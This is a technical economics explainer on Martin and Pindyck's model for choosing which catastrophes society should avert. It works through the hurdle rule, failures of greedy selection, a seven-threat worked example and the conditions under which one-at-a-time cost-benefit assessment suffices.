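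Earlier taxes do not change the share of remaining consumption that averting j is worth. They reduce consumption by the same percentage at every date, whether or not society goes on to avert j. Each remaining unit of consumption is then worth more, which makes the tax for j more painful and the consumption saved by averting j more valuable in the same proportion. Similarly, in the two-date example, averting the second catastrophe was worth a third of remaining consumption regardless of what society had paid to avert the first.

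Averting the mild threat is worth less once the severe one has been averted, whatever society paid to avert it. If a foreign donor pays the whole cost of averting the severe threat, the hurdle for the mild one is still 6.25. If society pays the 20% tax itself but the project fails completely, the hurdle for the mild threat is 1, as if society had never tried.

Martin and Pindyck also explain the higher hurdle by noting that society is willing to give up as much as w₁ to avert the first catastrophe, "so the remaining consumption is lower and marginal utility is higher". This increases the utility loss from the second tax. In their 2014 draft, they added that the second catastrophe would destroy fewer dollars of consumption, though the same percentage.

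This explanation describes a hypothetical payment of w₁, the most that society would pay, rather than the tax τ₁ that it does pay. A payment of w₁ exactly cancels the benefit of averting the first catastrophe, so it multiplies utility by 1 + B₁, the same number that appears in the hurdle. The algebra is therefore correct. In this model, however, a cheaper first project would not make a second easier to justify, though a reader could easily conclude from the explanation that it would. The American Economic Association's summary, which cites the fall in background risk, is closer to the mechanism here.

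The cancellation depends on the taxes compounding. If taxes of 20% and 10% were instead added, they would take 30% of the original consumption, and the second would take 12.5% of what the first had left. K for the mild threat would rise from 0.23 to 0.31 and would depend on what society had already spent. Martin and Pindyck prefer compounding because catastrophes in their model also destroy percentages of consumption. They note that it is also the more cautious choice for their argument. Adding the taxes may be more realistic for a programme with a fixed price in dollars, and it strengthens the case against averting everything.

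### Why society can't just start with the best project

Martin and Pindyck show that starting with the best single project and adding the next best until no other project passes the hurdle can miss the best set. Their example has one large catastrophe and two identical smaller ones. With η at 2, averting the large one is worth 50% of consumption and costs a third, so B is 1 and K is 0.5. Averting either smaller one is worth 37.5% and costs 20%, so B is 0.6 and K is 0.25.

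If society could avert only one catastrophe, it should avert the large one, which scores 2/1.5, or 1.33, rather than a smaller one, which scores 1.28. Averting all three scores higher, at 3.2/2.34, or 1.37. But the best choice is to avert only the two smaller ones, which scores 2.2/1.56, or 1.41.

A society that averted the large catastrophe first would then avert only one of the two smaller ones. After averting the large one, it would face a hurdle of 2. Each smaller one has a ratio of 2.4, so society would add one of them and reach a score of 1.39. That would raise the hurdle to 2.6, above 2.4, and society would stop. No single addition or removal would then help. Society could do better only by averting the remaining small one instead of the large one. So although every project in the best set must pass the hurdle, a set in which every project passes may not be the best.

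The next table shows how the answer changes with η if every w and τ stays the same. It converts the scores into equivalent permanent rises in consumption, so the columns are comparable.

| Society averts | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large one only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| One smaller one only | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Large one and one smaller one | 50% | 39% | 26% |
| Both smaller ones | 50% | 41% | 30% |
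| All three | 61% | 37% | 14% |

Society should avert all three catastrophes when η is 1.5, only the two smaller ones when η is 2, and only the large one when η is 3. Once w and τ are given, the gain from a single project doesn't depend on η, but the gain from combining projects falls quickly as η rises.

Another natural procedure is to rank projects by their ratio of benefit to cost and work down the list. Pindyck rejected this idea too, and MIT Sloan, where he teaches, quotes him as saying, "It doesn't work." The procedure does find the best set in the three-catastrophe example, although the paper's conclusion cites that example as proof that it fails. The two smaller catastrophes have the higher ratios, so a society working down the list would avert both, find that the large one fails its hurdle of 2.2, and stop.

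A pair of projects in one of the paper's footnotes proves that choosing projects in order of their ratio of B to K can miss the best set. The first project has a B of 8 and a K of 0.4, a ratio of 20. The second has a B of 36 and a K of 4, a ratio of 9. (With η at 4, the first would be worth 52% of consumption and cost 11%, while the second would be worth 70% and cost 42%.) Working down the list, society would start with the first project and score 6.43. Adding the second would leave the score unchanged, but the second project alone would score 7.40.

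Best-first choice fails for a general reason, which is easier to see after taking the logarithm of the score:

log V(S) = log(1 + ΣB_i) − Σ log(1 + K_i).

The first term has diminishing returns, since a project adds less to it when society has already chosen others, and the second term is a sum of costs. Computer scientists call a function with diminishing returns submodular, and they meet the same problem when choosing where to place sensors or which products to sell. *Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity* (Harshaw, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a "bad element" can be chosen first because it offers the largest net gain, after which nothing else is worth its cost, even though some of the other options had much better ratios of benefit to cost.

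Their remedy is to give benefits a low weight at first and raise it with each round. With three catastrophes, the method counts four ninths of each project's addition to the first term in round one, two thirds in round two and all of it in round three. In the example above, no project covers its cost in round one. The method then picks one of the smaller catastrophes in round two and the other in round three, which together make up the best set.

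The method will not always do so. Harshaw and colleagues prove that the logarithm of the final score is at least about 63% of the best set's first term, minus all of that set's costs. In this example, that guarantees a score of only 1.05, while the method achieves 1.41. They also show that no fast method can guarantee more for problems of this general kind.

When the list of catastrophes is short, society can score every possible set. Seven catastrophes have 128 possible sets and twenty have about a million, which a computer can check in moments. Each additional catastrophe doubles the number of sets, so shortcuts become useful only for long lists. Collecting every w and τ in one list is harder, because different agencies usually hold the figures.

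### Many small catastrophes

The hurdle can matter even when each catastrophe is small. Suppose society faces many identical, independent threats, each with a w of 2% and a τ of 1.5%. Under the one-at-a-time test, society would avert them all, but averting 200 would take 95% of its consumption.

If society averts m of them, the score is (1 + mB)/(1+K)^m. Treating m as a continuous number and setting the derivative to zero gives the best number to avert:

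m* = 1/log(1+K) − 1/B.

| η | B | K | Number to avert | Total share of consumption taxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 17 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.041 | 0.031 | 9 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.062 | 0.046 | 6 | 9% |

Martin and Pindyck print K = 0.031 for the last row, but that is the value for η = 3. The correct value is about 0.046, which gives their answer of 6. The 2014 draft has the same error.

The ratio of B to K is about 1.34 in every row, so the number to avert falls as η rises because each prevention raises the hurdle by more. With η at 2, each prevention adds 0.02, and the hurdle passes 1.34 after 17. With η at 4, each adds 0.06, and the hurdle passes 1.34 after six.

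The total number of threats doesn't affect these answers, because the example fixes w at 2%. In practice it would, because the threats that society doesn't avert are background risk, which raises w. So w would be higher for each of 200 small threats than for each of 50.

### How small threats crowd out a large one

Small threats can also change what society should do about a large one. Suppose there are many small catastrophes, each with benefit b and cost k in utility terms, and one large catastrophe with benefit B and cost K. Society will avert small ones until the hurdle is too high for the next. If it then decides to avert the large one, the hurdle rises further, and some of the small projects no longer pass. Society should drop about B/b of them, which returns total benefits to their previous level.

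The large project is therefore in competition with a bundle of small ones that offers the same total benefit, and society should choose whichever is cheaper. In logarithms the bundle costs (B/b) × log(1+k) and the large project costs log(1+K). Society should avert the large catastrophe if

B / log(1+K) > b / log(1+k).

This assumes that m can take any value and that society would avert at least some small catastrophes whether or not it averted the large one.

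Martin and Pindyck illustrate the condition with small catastrophes that are each worth 1% of consumption to avert and cost 0.5%, with η at 4. If society faces only these, it should avert about 34 of them. A large catastrophe that costs 5% to avert would, on its own, be worth averting whenever w was above 5%. With the small ones present, w has to be above 8.7%, because about ten small projects together cost 5% and are worth 8.7%. If each small project cost only 0.25%, w would have to be above 15%.

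When all the projects are fairly small, the large one is worth doing roughly when its ratio of w to τ exceeds that of the small ones, as Martin and Pindyck note in the 2014 draft. A project that would be well worth doing by itself can therefore be crowded out by a collection of small ones with slightly higher ratios. This effect is strongest when there are many small projects. If there were only three or four, society could carry them all out, and the hurdle for the large one would hardly rise.

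### Results that hold for any list

Society should never avert a catastrophe if w is at or below τ, because B/K is then at most 1 and the hurdle is at least 1, whatever else society averts. Adding other projects can make a project that is worthwhile on its own no longer worth doing, but it can't make a bad project worthwhile.

At the other extreme, some projects belong in the best set regardless of which others are in it. The hurdle is highest when society averts every other catastrophe on the list, so a project that passes then would also pass with any smaller set and should always go ahead. Averting the severe threat in the earlier example is such a project, since its ratio is 9.3 and its hurdle can't exceed 1.56. When the list includes every threat that society faces, this condition is the same as the no-background test. A society that follows that test may do too little, but it will never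 pick a project that it should have left out.

If at least one project has w above τ, society should avert something, because that project alone scores more than 1. But the best set may not include that project.

One project is strictly better than another if it has both a higher benefit and a lower cost. Society should never choose the worse project and leave out the better one, since swapping them would raise the score's numerator and lower its denominator. So a project with both the highest w and the lowest τ always belongs in the best set, if its w is above its τ. Most real choices are harder because the more valuable project usually costs more.

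Martin and Pindyck also prove that if η is high enough, with every w and τ fixed, society should avert exactly one catastrophe, the one with the highest (1−τ)/(1−w). As η rises, willingness to pay for averting a set approaches willingness to pay for averting its most valuable member. Averting further catastrophes then adds almost nothing to the benefit, while the taxes still compound. In the example with the severe and mild threats, where η is only 3, willingness to pay is already just 61.7% for averting both, against 60% for averting the severe one alone.

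They show the approach to this limit with eight imaginary catastrophes, drawing each w and τ at random from values up to 50%. Six of the eight had w above τ. Society should avert all six when η is close to 1, four when η is 2, three when it is 3, two when it is 4 and one when it is 5. A catastrophe can drop out of the best set as η rises and then return. The one they call "doomsday" is in the set at values below 3, is not in it at 3 or 4, and is the only one that society should avert at 5. When Martin and Pindyck divided every w and τ by ten in the 2014 draft, η had to exceed 51 before society should avert only one.

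The result about very high η describes the scoring formula better than any real society. As η rises, w for each real threat also changes, and for the kinds of losses in the previous section, expected utility becomes undefined before η gets very high. With log utility (η = 1), the hurdle disappears and the one-at-a-time test gives the right answer. For values between these extremes, Martin and Pindyck found no simple rule to replace comparing the sets.

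## Solving a list of seven catastrophes by hand

Martin and Pindyck apply their rule to seven threats, which form 128 possible sets. Two quick tests usually settle most of the list, so anyone with a calculator can find the best set without scoring them all. The inputs are illustrations from 2015, not current estimates, and Martin and Pindyck call them "very rough".

| Threat | λ | Average time between events | β | Average loss of consumption | τ |
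|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 50 years | 5 | 17% | 2% |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.004 | 250 years | 4 | 20% | 4% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 25 years | 17 | 5.6% | 3% |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 25 years | 32 | 3% | 3% |
| Floods | 0.17 | 6 years | 100 | 1% | 2% |
| Storms | 0.14 | 7 years | 100 | 1% | 2% |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 33 years | 100 | 1% | 1% |

### Where the numbers come from

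Martin and Pindyck chose the λ of 0.02 for pandemics themselves, because the experts they consulted called another pandemic likely but gave no probability. This λ implies a roughly one in five chance of a pandemic over ten years. Martin and Pindyck also knew of no estimate of the cost of prevention. They guessed that identifying and isolating infected travellers and building the capacity to make vaccines quickly could cost 2% of GDP or more.

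They define a climate catastrophe as warming of about 5 to 7°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, reviewed 22 studies and put the chance of that by 2100 at 5 to 10%. They assume a 20% chance within 50 or 60 years, which they describe as the pessimistic end of the range. A 10% chance by 2100 would make λ only about 0.001, a quarter of their figure. Their 20% loss is the midpoint of estimates running from 10 to 30% of world GDP. They base the cost of averting the catastrophe on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 emissions treaty, which studies expected to cost 1 to 3% of GDP. They double the midpoint of that range, assuming that a stricter target would cost twice as much.

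The λ for nuclear terrorism averages two estimates. In a 2004 book, Graham Allison put the chance of an attack on the United States within ten years at about 50%, which implies a λ of 0.07. Others put it at around 5%, which implies 0.005. The average is 0.0375, which the paper rounds to 0.04, and nearly all of it comes from Allison's figure. The loss combines a million American deaths, equivalent to a 1.5% fall in consumption, with a 4% fall in GDP as trade shrinks and governments spend heavily to stop further attacks. The cost covers more intelligence work and the inspection of every shipping container entering the country.

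Martin and Pindyck give bioterrorism the same λ and τ as nuclear terrorism because they assume that the two are about equally likely and equally expensive to prevent. They expect a bioterrorist attack to cause few deaths and a 3% fall in GDP.

The three natural disasters have the best data on frequency. Between 1970 and 2008, 196 countries suffered 2,597 disasters, or about one per country every three years. Roughly half were floods, 40% storms and 10% earthquakes. The data on losses are much weaker. Martin and Pindyck used a study by Cavallo, Galiani and colleagues (2013), who compared countries struck by large disasters with estimates of how they would have fared otherwise. Only the deadliest 1% of disasters had a statistically significant effect, leaving GDP 28% lower ten years later. From this and some statistically insignificant results for smaller disasters, Martin and Pindyck chose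 an average loss of 1%.

However, Cavallo and colleagues traced the effect of the largest disasters to two events that preceded radical political revolutions. After they controlled for the revolutions, even extremely large disasters had no significant effect on growth. This leaves little support for a permanent loss of 1% from the average flood, though it doesn't prove that the losses are zero. The assumed distribution also fits the original finding badly, because with β at 100, the chance that a disaster destroys at least 28% of consumption is about 1 in 200 trillion.

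The list also combines figures for different places, so no single society faces exactly these seven threats. The nuclear terrorism figures are for the United States, the climate losses are for the whole world, and the disaster rates are for an average country.

### A procedure that avoids most of the sets

A threat's hurdle, 1 plus the benefits of the other chosen projects, has a lowest and a highest possible value even before society has chosen anything. Comparing each threat's B/K with these two values gives a procedure in four steps:

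1. Work out B/K for every threat, measuring B with all the others in place. Drop any threat whose ratio is 1 or less, since it fails the one-at-a-time test.
2. For each threat that remains, add 1 to the benefits of all the other remaining threats. This is the highest hurdle it could face. Accept the threat if its ratio is higher.
3. Add 1 to the benefits of the accepted threats. This is the lowest hurdle that any undecided threat could face. Drop those whose ratios do not exceed it.
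4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. If some threats are still undecided, score each combination of them together with the accepted ones.

If step 1 drops nothing and the list is complete, the first pass through step 2 is the no-background test. Dropping a threat lowers the highest hurdle for the others, and accepting one raises the lowest hurdle, so each pass can settle threats that the previous one could not.

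### The answer when η is 2

With g and δ both at 2%, the inputs give these values:

| Threat | w | B | K | B/K | Highest hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 15.9% | 0.189 | 0.020 | 9.27 | 1.32 |
| Climate catastrophe | 4.8% | 0.050 | 0.042 | 1.21 | 1.46 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 8.6% | 0.095 | 0.031 | 3.06 | 1.42 |
| Bioterrorism | 4.7% | 0.049 | 0.031 | 1.58 | 1.46 |
| Floods | 6.1% | 0.065 | 0.020 | 3.18 | 1.45 |
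| Storms | 5.1% | 0.053 | 0.020 | 2.62 | 1.46 |
| Earthquakes | 1.1% | 0.011 | 0.010 | 1.13 | 1.50 |

All seven ratios are above 1, so step 1 drops nothing. In step 2, the ratios for the virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms all exceed their highest hurdles, so society should avert these five. Their benefits add up to 0.45, which makes the lowest hurdle for the other two 1.45. The ratios for climate (1.21) and earthquakes (1.13) are below that, so society should not avert them.

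Averting the five is as good as a permanent 28.5% rise in consumption, compared with 27.3% for averting all seven. An ordinary cost-benefit test would not reveal this difference, even if applied to all seven as a package, because their total benefit of 0.513 far exceeds their total cost of 0.188. The five include bioterrorism but not climate, although society would pay almost the same to avert either, because averting a climate catastrophe costs 4% of consumption and averting bioterrorism costs 3%.

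### The answer when η is 4

| Threat | w | B | K | B/K | Highest hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 30.9% | 2.030 | 0.062 | 32.50 | 3.38 |
| Climate catastrophe | 18.0% | 0.812 | 0.130 | 6.23 | 4.60 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 14.1% | 0.580 | 0.096 | 6.06 | 4.83 |
| Bioterrorism | 7.9% | 0.280 | 0.096 | 2.93 | 5.13 |
| Floods | 9.6% | 0.356 | 0.062 | 5.70 | 5.06 |
| Storms | 8.2% | 0.293 | 0.062 | 4.69 | 5.12 |
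| Earthquakes | 2.0% | 0.063 | 0.031 | 2.05 | 5.35 |

Again every threat passes the one-at-a-time test. Step 2 accepts the virus, climate, nuclear terrorism and floods, whose benefits add up to 3.78. The lowest hurdle is then 4.78. Bioterrorism and earthquakes are far below it, and storms, at 4.69, narrowly miss. Storms would pass if averting them cost 1.96% of consumption instead of 2%. If society averted them anyway, it would lose the equivalent of less than 0.04% of consumption.

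Climate enters the set because a higher η gives more weight to severe losses, and a climate catastrophe is rare but severe. With β at 4, the denominator of its utility-loss rate, β−η+1, falls from 3 to 1 as η rises from 2 to 4, which is close to the limit of zero. The utility-loss rate rises ninefold, while the cost in utility terms only triples. For bioterrorism, with β at 32, both roughly triple. The fall in A also raises every threat's ratio by a factor of about 1.8, but for bioterrorism and storms that isn't enough to match the rise in the hurdle.

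### When the two tests do not settle everything

One pass through the steps is enough at both of these values of η, but when η is 3.5, climate needs a second. Its ratio of 2.55 is below its highest hurdle of 2.60, so step 2 does not accept it. Step 2 accepts the virus, nuclear terrorism, floods and storms, which puts the lowest hurdle at 2.43. Climate clears that, but bioterrorism and earthquakes do not. Once those two are ruled out, the highest hurdle for climate is also 2.43, so society should avert it.

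The procedure can also stall completely. In the earlier example of one large catastrophe and two identical smaller ones, the large one has a ratio of 2 and a highest hurdle of 2.2, while each smaller one has a ratio of 2.4 and a highest hurdle of 2.6. Each ratio is above 1 but below the corresponding highest hurdle, so the steps neither accept nor drop anything, and society has to score the sets.

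Aurland-Bredesen (2020), in *The Benefit-Cost Ratio as a Decision Criteria When Managing Catastrophes*, developed a similar method for a society that can remove any share p of a threat. The tax rises in proportion to p, and the best share for a threat considered by itself is

p = (1/τ − (η−1)/B) / η.

A result of 1 or more means averting the threat completely, and a result of zero or less means doing nothing. Using the B measured with all the other threats in place gives an upper bound on the right share to avert, and using the B measured as if the threat were the only one gives a lower bound.

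She draws three propositions from these bounds. If averting or reducing a threat is justified at the lower bound, society should do so whatever other threats it faces. If no action is justified at the upper bound, society should leave the threat alone. If one threat has higher upper and lower bounds than every other, and is worth averting, society should avert it first. The first two follow from Martin and Pindyck's results, as she notes, and the third is new.

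With η at 2, the bounds for bioterrorism are 1.7 and 6.4, so society should avert it. The bounds for climate are −2.0 and 2.6, which leaves the question open. Aurland-Bredesen then recalculates the upper bounds without the background risk from the threats already accepted, and the upper bound for climate falls to −1.9. Her answers match those of the 2015 paper for both values of η, with a slight exception for storms. At η = 4, her model would remove about 27% of the storm risk, while the all-or-nothing model removes none.

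Her third proposition needs more care. With η at 2, she ranks the virus first and floods second. But a society that has averted the virus would gain more from averting nuclear terrorism next than from averting floods. Averting the virus and nuclear terrorism is as good as a 22.0% rise in consumption, compared with 20.4% for the virus and floods. The bounds depend heavily on the ratio of benefit to cost, and floods have a slightly higher ratio than nuclear terrorism but a smaller total benefit.

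Her bounds leave a case undecided when society should act if every other threat remains but should do nothing if there were no others. She tried many combinations of w and τ against the background risk from the seven threats. The bounds settled 90% of them when η was 2 and 76% when it was 4. Undecided cases are more common when prevention is expensive or background risk is high. Recalculating the bounds can settle some of them, but only if the first pass has settled at least one threat.

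### How the set changes with η and δ

Martin and Pindyck regard η and δ as choices for policymakers, with no single correct value for either. They cite work in macroeconomics and finance that puts δ at 2 to 5%, and note that some economists, including Nicholas Stern, think it should be zero on ethical grounds. The table below shows the results of the procedure for twelve combinations. Society should avert the virus and nuclear terrorism in every case, so the table lists only the other threats it should avert.

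| | δ = 1% | δ = 2% | δ = 3% | δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 2 | All five others | Bioterrorism, floods, storms | Floods, storms | Floods, storms |
| η = 3 | Climate, floods, storms | Floods, storms | Floods, storms | Floods |
| η = 4 | Climate, floods, storms | Climate, floods | Climate, floods | Climate |

A higher δ makes every B smaller, because losses far in the future count for less. With η at 2 and δ at 3%, climate and earthquakes no longer pass even the one-at-a-time test. The hurdle falls too, but in this table no threat joins the set as δ rises.

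The effect of η is less regular. With δ at 2%, society should avert all seven threats when η is close to 1, and all except climate when it is 1.5. Climate is also excluded when η is 2 or 3, but included again at 3.5. The chart in the 2015 paper, which covers a wider range of both numbers, has thirteen different best sets, all of which include the virus. When η is 4, the model has no answer if δ is below about 0.5%, because A is then negative. Someone who accepts Stern's argument for a δ of zero therefore can't use this list with η at 4.

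### Reporting a result this fragile

The best set excludes climate change when η = 2 but includes it when η = 4, so reporting how often each threat is in the best set is more informative than reporting the set for a single value of η. Across the twelve combinations, the virus and nuclear terrorism are always in the best set, floods are in it eleven times, storms eight times, climate change six times, bioterrorism twice and earthquakes once.

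These counts still take the other inputs as given, which is a serious limitation for nuclear terrorism. If its λ is 0.005, as Allison's critics believed, averting nuclear terrorism is worth less than it costs whether η is 2 or 4. The same is true of bioterrorism if its λ is also 0.005. If the λ for climate is 0.001, the figure implied by a 10% chance by 2100, climate is not in the best set at either value of η. If floods, storms and earthquakes cause no lasting loss, society should avert the virus, nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism when η is 2, and the virus, climate and nuclear terrorism when η is 4.

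An analyst can also work out how much an input would have to change to alter the decision. The assumed cost of averting the virus, 2% of consumption, is only a guess, but the virus would stay in the set at either value of η even if the cost were 12%. For climate, doubling the full range of estimates for Kyoto would put the cost of averting the catastrophe between 2 and 6%. When η is 2, society should avert it if the cost is below 3.4%, so better cost estimates could change the decision. When η is 4, the threshold is 5.7%, near the top of the range. Martin and Pindyck recommend this exercise for finding the inputs that most need research.

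The score formula also shows how much society would lose by choosing the wrong set. The next table keeps δ at 2% and gives the loss compared with the best set for each η, as a share of consumption.

| Society averts | η = 2 | η = 3 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus, nuclear, bioterrorism, floods, storms | 0 | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Virus, nuclear, floods, storms | 0.4% | 0 | 1.8% |
| Virus, nuclear, climate, floods | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0 |
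| Virus, nuclear, climate, floods, storms | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| All seven | 0.9% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

The fourth set isn't the best at any of the three values of η, but it never loses more than 0.9% of consumption, while each set that is best at one value loses at least 1.8% at another. Officials who can't agree on η might reasonably settle on the fourth set. Averting everything loses less than 1.8% at η = 2 and 3, and its 1.9% loss at η = 4 is smaller than the 2.7% loss from the set that is best at η = 2.

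## When one-at-a-time assessment is good enough

The one-at-a-time test goes wrong because averting one catastrophe lowers the value of averting the others. The size of that effect depends on the utility function, how society pays for prevention and how long the damage lasts. Under some assumptions the effect disappears or changes sign, and under others it is too small to affect any decision.

### Logarithmic utility

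Losing a given percentage of consumption C lowers utility by an amount proportional to C^(1−η). When η is 1, the exponent is zero, so a 10% loss lowers utility by the same amount in rich and poor societies. Averting one threat still makes the future richer, but this no longer affects the value of averting another.

Martin and Pindyck prove that the one-at-a-time test is exactly right in this case. Let m_i be the average fall in the logarithm of consumption when catastrophe i strikes. The expected logarithm of consumption at date t is then (g − Σλ_i m_i)t, and adding it up over all future dates, discounted at δ, gives welfare of

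W = (g − Σλ_i m_i) / δ².

Averting catastrophe i adds λ_i m_i/δ² to welfare, and the tax that pays for it adds log(1−τ_i)/δ, which is negative. Willingness to pay is the tax at which the two cancel, so −log(1−w_i) = λ_i m_i/δ. No other threat appears in this formula. The total change in welfare from averting a set S is

(1/δ) × sum over S of log[(1−τ_i) / (1−w_i)].

Each term concerns one catastrophe and is positive when w exceeds τ, so society can decide on each threat separately.

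### When η is below 1

If η is below 1, a 10% loss reduces utility more in a rich society than in a poor one. Background risk then makes prevention less valuable, and averting one catastrophe makes averting the next more valuable.

In the two-date example with η at 0.5, the utility of consumption C is 2√C. Society would give up 27% of its consumption to avert A if B did not exist, but only 23% with B still a threat. Suppose averting each catastrophe costs 24% of consumption. Welfare is 3.00 if society does nothing, 2.98 if it averts one catastrophe and 3.04 if it averts both. Society should therefore avert both, even though each fails the one-at-a-time test.

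The hurdle is still 1 + ΣB, but B is now negative, so each prevention lowers the hurdle. Any project that passes the one-at-a-time test therefore belongs in the best set, although the test may reject others that belong there. The rule that society should never avert a catastrophe whose w is below τ no longer holds.

### The evidence on η

One-at-a-time assessment can still give the right answer when η is above 1. For the list of seven threats, with g and δ at 2%, it does so until η reaches about 1.35, when it begins to wrongly favor averting the climate catastrophe. The range of 1 to 4 common in public economics spans that point, while the range of 2 to 5 that Martin and Pindyck take from finance and macroeconomics lies entirely above it.

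The finance figures are weaker support than they appear, because η combines attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality between dates. Many models in finance separate the two with what economists call recursive preferences. Let γ be relative risk aversion and let θ measure the dislike of unevenness over time. (Economists usually report 1/θ, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution.) Each threat then lowers welfare as much as a certain fall in the growth rate of

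ℓ_i = λ_i × (E[z^(1−γ)] − 1) / (γ−1),

and the discount rate A becomes

A = δ + (θ−1)(g − Σℓ_i).

Benefits still add and costs still multiply, but θ replaces η in the definitions of B and K. Risk aversion determines how bad each threat is, while θ alone determines whether averting one threat lowers the value of averting another. If θ is 1, the one-at-a-time test gives the right answer at any level of risk aversion.

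With γ at 4, society should avert four of the seven threats if θ is also 4, and all seven if θ is 1.

Baker, Hollifield and Osambela (2018), in *Preventing Controversial Catastrophes*, fit a model with recursive preferences to data on stock returns and economic growth. These preferences separate risk aversion from θ, which measures how reluctant people are to accept lower consumption at one date in return for more at another. The model's elasticity of intertemporal substitution is above 1, which puts θ below 1, where averting one threat raises the value of averting the others. Evidence of high risk aversion in financial markets therefore does not show that the one-at-a-time test fails. The test fails only if θ is well above 1.

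### Costs that slow growth

A referee of the 2015 paper pointed out that the problem also separates if costs reduce the growth rate of consumption rather than its level. Suppose averting catastrophe i lowers growth by t_i a year. If society averts a set S, the discount rate becomes

A + sum over S of [L_i − (η−1)t_i].

Project i raises this rate, and so improves welfare, if L_i exceeds (η−1)t_i, regardless of what else society does. When η is 2, averting the mega-virus is worth half a percentage point of annual growth, whether society faces one threat or seven.

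Martin and Pindyck concede the point in a footnote. They prefer costs in levels because that is the convention, and they call growth-rate costs "much less reasonable". They don't argue this at length, but they are right about most of the programmes on their list. Inspecting shipping containers or keeping vaccine factories ready takes a fairly steady share of output. No inspection service has costs that rise like those of losing half a percentage point of growth, which would take almost nothing in the first year, 5% of consumption after ten years and 39% after a hundred.

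Growth-rate costs make more sense for measures that discourage research or investment. If such a measure is listed alongside ordinary programmes, society can judge it in isolation, since the condition above doesn't depend on the other projects. But adopting it still raises the hurdle for the ordinary programmes, because it increases A.

### Costs that add

If taxes add instead of compounding, the case against averting everything is stronger, as earlier examples showed. One-at-a-time assessment is also no longer exact with logarithmic utility. Suppose that η is 1 in the two-date example and that each catastrophe costs 25% of original consumption to avert. Society would give up 29% to avert either one alone, so the first is worth averting. The second tax then takes 25 of the remaining 75 points, or 33%, which is more than the 29% society would give up. Averting both leaves society exactly as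 well off as averting neither.

Adding the taxes is probably closer to the truth than compounding them when programmes run at the same time. Inspecting a port takes the same number of people whether or not the country also pays for vaccine factories. For taxes of a few per cent, the choice hardly matters. The seven taxes on the list take 15.8% of consumption if they compound and 17% if they add, and the best set is the same either way when η is 2 or 4. When η is 2, though, the loss from averting all seven catastrophes instead of the best five is equivalent to 2.1% of society's original consumption if taxes add and 1.2% if they compound.

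### Cheap prevention

Martin and Pindyck show that comparing each project's benefit B with its cost K is a good approximation if total benefits are small. The test can also give the right decisions when total benefits are large, if prevention costs very little relative to what it achieves.

Suppose averting each of the seven threats cost only 0.1% of consumption. The next table compares three of them with the highest hurdle that could apply to them.

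| Threat | B/K, η = 2 | Highest hurdle | B/K, η = 4 | Highest hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 189 | 1.32 | 675 | 3.38 |
| Climate catastrophe | 50 | 1.46 | 270 | 4.60 |
| Earthquakes | 11 | 1.50 | 21 | 5.35 |

Every threat on the list easily clears its hurdle, so society should avert all seven, as it would under the one-at-a-time test. The valuations are still misleading, because when η is 4, the separate values of w add up to 91% of consumption, while averting all seven is worth only 44%. But the total cost is 0.7%, so an analyst who added up the separate values would still make the right decision.

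Prevention can cost a little more than that. Averting earthquakes, which has the smallest benefit on the list, would still belong in the best set alongside all the others at a cost of up to about 0.75% of consumption when η is 2, or 0.4% when η is 4.

A low cost is not enough, however, if the benefit is also low. Suppose η is 2 and society has already averted the best five of the seven threats, which puts the hurdle at 1.45. A further threat that costs 0.1% to avert, and is worth 0.12% by the one-at-a-time measure, has a benefit-cost ratio of only 1.2, so it fails the hurdle. Averting it anyway would be equivalent to losing less than 0.02% of consumption. One such error hardly matters, but hundreds of agencies making the same error would waste a noticeable share of national income.

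### A government and a small funder

A government that sets the whole prevention budget changes A as it adds projects, so it needs the hurdle. A charitable foundation with $50 million to spend does not noticeably change A, so it can take everyone else's efforts as given.

If the foundation removes a small share p of threat j, the benefit is pL_j/A. A is the same for every threat, so it cancels when the foundation compares threats. The foundation should fund the project that removes the most L per dollar. When η is 2, L is twice as large for the mega-virus as for nuclear terrorism, so a grant that would remove 0.01% of either risk does twice as much good against the virus, regardless of what governments do about floods or climate change. When η is 4, it does 3.5 times as much good.

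Other people's plans still affect what a grant can achieve, since a government that has already paid for the best work on pandemics leaves less for the foundation to do. They also affect whether donors should spend money on prevention at all or leave it for consumption. If governments avert the best five threats when η is 2, A rises by 45% and the benefit of averting either of the other two falls by 31%. The ranking of those two doesn't change, but averting the climate threat is now worth 3.4% of consumption instead of 4.8%. A foundation should therefore base its assessment on the risks that will remain after others have carried out their plans, rather than on today's risks.

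This advantage disappears if the funder is large enough to influence governments. If a grant leads a government to cut its own spending on the same threat, the grant's real effect is whatever the government does with the money it saves.

### One-off events and recovery

The main model lets catastrophes recur and makes their damage permanent. If society faces a single threat that can strike only once, Martin and Pindyck's method gives a benefit in utility terms of

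B = [λ / (λ+ρ)] × (E[z^(1−η)] − 1), where ρ = δ + (η−1)g.

The fraction λ/(λ+ρ) reflects how soon the event is likely to come. When η is 2, averting an event with a λ of 0.02 and an average loss of a quarter of consumption is worth 14% of consumption if the event can happen only once, and 25% if it can recur.

One-off threats also affect each other much less. The table starts with a threat like the mega-virus, with g and δ at 2%, then adds an identical but independent second threat. The gap between the two values of w is the error in the one-at-a-time test once society has averted the second threat.

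| | η = 2, alone | η = 2, with a second threat | η = 4, alone | η = 4, with a second threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both can recur | 12.5% | 14.3% | 14.5% | 26.3% |
| Each can strike once | 7.7% | 8.0% | 8.4% | 9.4% |

For two one-off threats, the one-at-a-time test overstates w by at most about one percentage point in the table, so it would mislead only in close cases. Each threat can strike only once, which limits the total loss. When threats can recur, losses accumulate without limit, and the worst futures are poor enough to dominate the calculation. Of the seven threats, only the climate catastrophe is plausibly a one-off event, so treating it as one would leave most of the interdependence in place.

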